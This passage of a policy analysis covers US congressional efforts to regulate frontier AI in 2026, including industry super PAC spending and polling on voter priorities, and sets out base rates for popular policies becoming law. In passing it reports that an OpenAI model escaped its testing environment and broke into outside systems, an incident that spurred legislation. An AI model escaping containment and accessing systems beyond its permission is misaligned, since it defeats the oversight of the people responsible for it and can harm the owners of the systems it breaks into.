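The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action and reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake" and said states had protected families from technology companies while Congress stalled. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts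 urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, backed by three members from each party. It kept the audits and incident reports but narrowed the preemption to the catastrophic risks the bill covered. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan said this change had answered the main concern of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, which then backed the bill. In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Senate leaders to go further and let states exceed federal rules, citing "rising public concern".

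This is the best evidence in the fight that public opinion had some effect, though it worked through organized groups. Groups that advertise in a member's home state threaten to make voters notice an issue, and the threat is more credible when voters already agree with the advertiser. But Trahan's office credited the change to the concerns of advocates and experts, who might have won it without the polls.

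### A summer of incidents without a law

July 2026 was about as good a time for AI legislation as supporters could have expected. An OpenAI model had just escaped its testing environment and broken into outside systems. Houchin sponsored both the FRONTIER Act and the under-16 social media ban, and cited the escape when the FRONTIER Act came out. Another House bill would have let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

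Congress still didn't pass any of these safeguards, and members went home to campaign without passing a law on frontier models. House committees approved some AI measures, including one to put the federal AI standards office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee by mid-September had reached the House floor. In the Senate's last week before the elections, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only action Congress could plausibly take was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs.

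This episode is the most damaging to the view that public demand produces law. Large majorities wanted rules, a dramatic incident had shown why, and a bipartisan bill was available. But the bill was only two months old, and Congress passes few major laws in the autumn of an election year. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI than before but expected the process to be slow.

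### Industry money and the midterms

AI companies' executives and investors tried to shape the next Congress through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. A rival network, Public First, supported candidates who favored AI safeguards.

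Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked this spending for The Intercept. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes his figures, the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act. Bores lost his Democratic primary for Congress in June, so having written a popular kind of law was not enough to win him the nomination. He said the spending had at least raised the profile of AI as an issue. Leading the Future was more cautious after that. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million.

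AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet, which was in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Broader totals combine AI with cryptocurrency, whose super PACs are much older. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted $250 million in spending by the two industries. Their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, having spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns and $28.3 million on winning ones. Their candidates did win in safe seats, where they would have won without the spending.

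These losses don't show that voters punished candidates for being close to AI companies. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, but so did many other Republicans. Democrats won both chambers, flipping at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). Manny Rutinel, a main author of Colorado's AI law, unseated a Republican congressman that night, but the national swing may explain his victory better than his record on AI does.

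Observers disagree about how much AI contributed to the swing. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Trahan cites exit polls in which voters called AI and data centers a major factor. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Hashim wants and expects strong AI legislation, so his view goes against his interest and deserves extra weight.

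The ballot measures are the one clear case of public opinion becoming law, because voters made the decision themselves. Trahan counts more than 40 local votes on data centers in ten states, and says voters chose limits in all but one. But they were voting on buildings near their homes, whose effects on land and electricity they could see. Those votes are weak evidence of whether Congress will require safety tests, and voters can't bypass Congress with a national ballot measure.

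### The bills waiting for the new Congress

Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027, and the proposed AI bills have already become stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

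| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Reps. Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Main control | Binding safety standards, and power to block a release | A license before any release | Orders to fix or pause a model, but no binding federal standards |
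| Stage in early December 2026 | Discussion draft | Introduced | Revised text released |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for some unintended harms and let regulators limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Most of its requirements would start only after 18 months. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the act "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, much as Pallone described the KIDS Act. All three are proposals, and none can pass in 2027 unless its sponsors introduce it in the new Congress.

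Within eighteen months, the leading federal proposals went from banning state AI laws for ten years to letting stronger state laws stand. Most voters in AIPI's poll wanted states to have that power, at least until Congress acts. But the shift reduced Republican support. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking, and Maloy is the only Republican sponsoring any of the three.

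Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in the first few months of 2027 that is stronger than the original FRONTIER Act. On the morning after the election, he thought Democrats might have 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump could still veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted yes, that would require about eleven Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives, so a law in 2027 very likely needs Trump's signature.

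The idea that Trump would sign such a law is less far-fetched than it was when he was trying to stop state laws. In June 2026 he set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. By December, Hashim and his colleagues described Schiff's licensing plan as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Trump might sign a law that resembles his own policy, or he might say the policy makes a law unnecessary.

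Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want to curb the development of superintelligence and halt new data centers. Scott Peters, a California moderate who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, has called the AI debate "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact". Pallone, who is in line to lead the House committee that handled the KIDS Act, has promised to "rein in Big Tech" but hasn't yet chosen among the AI bills. Control of both chambers won't settle these differences by itself. Republicans controlled both throughout 2026, and the House and Senate still couldn't agree on a children's safety bill.

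## How much voters care, and how often majorities get their way

Members of Congress risk little by disagreeing over a popular bill if voters don't hold the delay against them. Whether voters do depends on the issue's salience, which is how much it matters to them compared with other issues. Someone can sincerely want safety tests for AI and still vote based only on grocery prices.

### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

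The share of Americans who treated AI as important in 2026 ranged from 1% to 77%, depending on the poll. For its *Most Important Problem* series, Gallup asks adults to name the country's biggest problem in their own words. From April onward, no more than 1% gave an answer that fell under "advancement of computers/technology". In May, Fox News asked registered voters how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 40% answered "extremely" and 37% "very".

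An October AP-NORC survey using a probability panel falls in between. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress, about as many as wanted investigations of the Trump administration. In the same survey, 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*.

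| Poll (2026) | What respondents did | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, from April | Named the most important problem in their own words | 1% or less | Government 26% |
| Navigator Research, October | Picked five priorities for the president and Congress | 21% | Inflation and cost of living 61% |
| AP-NORC, October (EconoTimes) | Said which issues were among the most important to their vote | 35% | Economy 85% |
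| AP-NORC, October (Sanders and Catalini) | Said what should be a high priority for the next Congress | About 40% | Lowering the cost of living about 80% |
| Fox News, May | Said how urgent federal action on AI regulation was | 77% | None |

The figures are compatible because the questions differed in how much they made AI compete with other issues. The Fox result barely measures how much voters care about AI, since nobody had to rank it above anything else. The same is true of Labow's report that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Gallup's question is too strict, because an issue can influence many votes without being anyone's single biggest problem. Navigator's limit of five is probably closest to the choice congressional leaders face when they allot floor time.

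Navigator also has the best trend data. The share of respondents placing AI among their top five issues rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest rise of any issue it tested. Support for more regulation rose much less over the same period, so the bigger change was in how much people cared. Most of that change happened within about two months, soon after the OpenAI model's escape in July, and it could reverse as quickly if AI drops out of the news.

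There is no comparable trend for social media. In AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a survey from December 2025, adults named up to five problems they wanted the government to work on. Neither AI nor social media made the top ten, although 13% was enough for a place. Gallup's technology category, which presumably includes complaints about social media too, never passed 1%. The nearest direct comparison comes from Narrative Strategies, a communications firm that asked 1,033 registered voters on opt-in panels in June 2026 how much they had recently seen, read or heard about several subjects. For AI, 48% answered "a lot", compared with 40% for social media and online platforms. That question measures exposure to news rather than importance. AI probably matters to more voters than social media does, but this is an inference from a few loosely related figures.

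Politicians can respond only to how much they think voters care. In April 2026, 6% of the senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues in the midterms, while 93% expected inflation to be. Staff were roughly right at the time, given Navigator's 7% a few months earlier. The survey predates the summer's incidents, so staff may now take the issue more seriously.

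Even voters who rank AI as a high priority don't all want the same law. A law on testing advanced models, for example, would do little for a voter worried about a data center's electricity use. When Navigator had people choose their two greatest concerns about AI, 44% picked safety and security, 35% the economy, and 35% effects on society such as fake content and dependence on AI. Some of AI's importance to voters also comes from data-center construction, which 30% of registered voters in Gallup's October survey rated as extremely important to their vote for Congress. That is a lot for a subject that few politicians discussed two years ago, though 47% gave the same rating to the situation in Iran. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as the leading issues in that survey.

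Neither party had a clear advantage on AI before the midterms. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that Republicans had a small lead in a New York Times/Siena poll on which party voters trusted to handle the issue. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a "significant advantage". Since the results differed so much within a week, many voters probably hadn't connected the issue to a party yet. Both parties could therefore decide to compete for it, but neither could count on voters to reward it for passing a law.

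### Confidence in the government to regulate AI

Many of the people who want rules doubt that the government can write good ones. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that the share of adults with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in February 2026. The share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats, making Democrats the more skeptical party.

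The obvious explanation is that Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Donald Trump was president in 2026. To that extent, the question measures trust in whoever runs the executive branch more than any settled view about regulating AI. General distrust of the federal government also plays a part. In AP-NORC's December 2025 survey, only 11% were very or extremely confident that the federal government would make progress on the country's important problems. In both of Pew's surveys, 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, so distrust of government doesn't mean that people would rather leave AI to them.

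Low confidence in Congress could weaken demand for a law, since voters who expect Congress to write a bad one may not reward members for trying. So far, voters seem both doubtful of Congress and impatient for it to act. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos finding that most voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough and wanted new regulations.

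Voters agree more on developing AI carefully than on who should regulate it. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that eight in ten registered voters wanted careful development, while two in ten wanted to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress, which would have to pass any federal law, and 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation.

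That question exaggerates the disagreement because it allowed only one answer. When Fox asked about each institution separately in May 2026, 54% thought the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility, 51% said the same of the federal government and 39% of state governments. Many people evidently want more than one institution involved. Navigator let people name the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI, and 48% chose independent experts outside government and industry, ahead of a new federal agency (33%) and AI companies (21%). A law that relies on outside auditors would fit these views better than one that gives the whole job to a government office.

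### Support after hearing both sides

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation has tested, more directly than most pollsters, whether people still support AI rules after hearing good arguments against them. Its respondents read a briefing on a proposal, then arguments for and against it, and then say whether they favor it. Experts from both sides review the material beforehand so that it includes opponents' best arguments.

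The Program for Public Consultation surveyed 3,610 registered voters in February 2024 for *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024). After considering arguments for and against regulation, 81% favored making AI programs pass a test before use if they make decisions that significantly affect people, for example in healthcare, banking or hiring. Government audits of such programs had 77% support, and a new federal agency for AI had 74%. Majorities found many of the opposing arguments convincing, including the claim that regulation would stifle innovation, but larger majorities found the arguments in favor convincing.

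The Program for Public Consultation repeated several of the questions with 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports similar results, with 79% supporting testing before use and 78% supporting audits. Support for testing went from 76% in 2024 to 84% in 2025 among Republicans, and from 88% to 81% among Democrats. Those shifts may not be real, because the 2024 survey sampled registered voters and the 2025 survey sampled all adults. Still, most Republicans continued to support AI rules after the White House turned against them.

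These surveys are good evidence that support doesn't collapse when people read counterarguments, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a real legislative fight. Both samples came from opt-in panels, and the questionnaire compared the proposed tests to those for new drugs, a familiar and fairly popular kind of regulation. More importantly, an unattributed written argument is much milder than an advertising campaign or a party leader telling supporters that the bill is a trick by the other side. Even people who have thought carefully about AI for twenty minutes may not base their vote on it.

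### How often majority support becomes policy

Political scientists use "policy responsiveness" to mean how closely public policy follows public opinion. The best-known study is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favored or opposed a particular change in federal policy, then checked whether the change happened within four years. Changes with narrow majority support were adopted about 30% of the time, compared with about 43% for those with 80% support.

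Even a very popular change was more likely to fail than to pass. The American system makes it hard to change policy, so majorities get their way more easily when they want to keep things as they are. Changes with 80% support succeeded only 13 percentage points more often than those with a bare majority.

The paper became famous for a different result, about whose preferences matter. Gilens and Page estimated how policy outcomes varied with the views of people at the middle of the income distribution, people at the 90th percentile, and organized interest groups. They scaled each measure from 0 to 1, so a coefficient is roughly the change in the probability of adoption as a group goes from least to most favorable. When middle-income opinion was the only predictor, its coefficient was 0.64. When all three groups were included, it fell to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero,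 while the coefficient was 0.76 for people at the 90th percentile and 0.56 for interest groups.

Peter Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, replied that this matters less than it seems. The two income groups often differ in how strongly they support a policy, but they tend to rank policies in the same order. If politicians adopted the policies the middle liked most, they would end up with about the same policies as if they followed the affluent. Omar Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, used simulated data to show that the statistical method can badly underestimate the influence of middle-income citizens because their opinions correlate so closely with those of the affluent. He also pointed out that the full model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

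Gilens and Page could answer Enns that representation is fragile when people get what they want because richer people also want it. But this debate is mostly irrelevant to predicting an AI law, because the critics dispute who causes policy to change, and the 43% is just the share of very popular proposals that succeeded.

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated support for 39 policies in all fifty states, on subjects from abortion to law enforcement. Few polls include enough people from a small state to measure its opinion directly, so Lax and Phillips used national surveys to model how opinion varies with demographics and place, then applied the model to each state's population. States were more likely to have a policy when more of their residents supported it, but policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. State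 policies were also more polarized than state electorates, because officials followed party and ideology further than their voters' opinions justified. The party divide in state AI laws fits this pattern fairly well.

An older study, Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), is more encouraging. It examined changes in opinion rather than its level, using 357 cases between 1935 and 1979 in which opinion on a policy shifted significantly between two polls. By a year after the second poll, policy had moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of the cases and in the opposite direction in 22%. It hadn't moved in another 33%, and a few cases were unclear. People often quote a figure of 66% from this study, but that leaves out the cases in which policy stayed the same. Those cases matter for predicting whether Congress will pass a first general law on AI,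 because the question is whether policy will change at all.

(The two figures of 43% are a coincidence. Gilens and Page counted specific proposals that succeeded, whereas Page and Shapiro counted any movement in the right direction, which a modest disclosure law could satisfy.)

### Whether salience makes governments more responsive

Page and Shapiro found that policy followed opinion most often after large, lasting shifts on salient issues. The shift on AI has been large, at 22 points in about three years of YouGov's polling. But it is too recent to tell whether it will last, and the issue's salience began to rise only in the second half of 2026.

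Later research mostly supports the view that salience helps majorities get their way. In *Gay Rights in the States* (2009), Lax and Phillips found that public opinion had considerably more influence on more salient policies. In their 2012 study, they also found that salience was among the factors that most affected how often policy matched the majority. Paul Burstein reached the same conclusion in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), a review of published studies. A plausible explanation is that legislators can side with a donor or a lobbyist at little political risk when few people are watching.

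It is harder to tell how much of this is cause and effect, because researchers often use news coverage to measure salience, and reporters cover an issue more when legislators are already close to acting on it. Even high salience and broad support together don't guarantee a law. In April 2013, four months after the Sandy Hook school shooting, polls found that close to nine in ten Americans favored background checks for more gun sales. The bill to require them got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed, partly because the minority of Americans who opposed it cared a great deal and voted on the issue.

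Unlike gun control, AI regulation has no large bloc of ordinary voters against it, which helps its supporters. But some companies care intensely about it, and AI is much less salient to voters than guns were that spring.

### A base rate for one AI rule

The Maryland proposal for testing before use had 79% support in the summer of 2025. That is close enough to 80% to use Gilens and Page's rate, which gives the proposal about a 43% chance of becoming federal policy within four years of the survey, or by August 2029.

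Sixteen of those 48 months had passed by early December 2026 without such a rule. If the chance of adoption is the same every month, the probability of no adoption in the remaining 32 months is 0.57^(32/48), or about 0.69, which leaves about a 31% chance that the rule passes in time. That assumption is crude, since a new Congress with different leaders could make passage much more likely in some months than in others.

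Either number is a rough base rate, not a forecast, and doesn't account for anything particular to AI. Gilens and Page's data end in 2002, and the relationship between opinion and policy changes over time. Alan Monroe's *Public Opinion and Public Policy, 1980–1993* (1998) found that federal policy matched majority opinion on 55% of issues in those years, down from 63% in 1960–1979. The parties have since moved further apart, and senators now routinely require 60 votes for major bills, so the rate for recent proposals may well be lower.

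The four-year window is also arbitrary. A rule that passed in the fifth year would count as a failure.

The biggest problem with the 43% is that it averages very different issues. Some of the proposals had a president's support and no organized opposition, while others faced a rich industry or split the parties. It isn't obvious which of them the AI rule most resembles. Industry opposition should lower the estimate, and support from voters in both parties should raise it. Gilens and Page also relied on ordinary survey questions, without briefings, and fewer people might support the test if a pollster asked them without briefing them first. But even a bare majority would lower the four-year figure only to about 30%.

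All of this applies to one specific rule. Congress is more likely to pass at least one of the many popular AI proposals than any particular one. But disputes over preemption and a shortage of floor time can stop all of them at once, so the chance that at least one passes is lower than it would be if their chances were independent.
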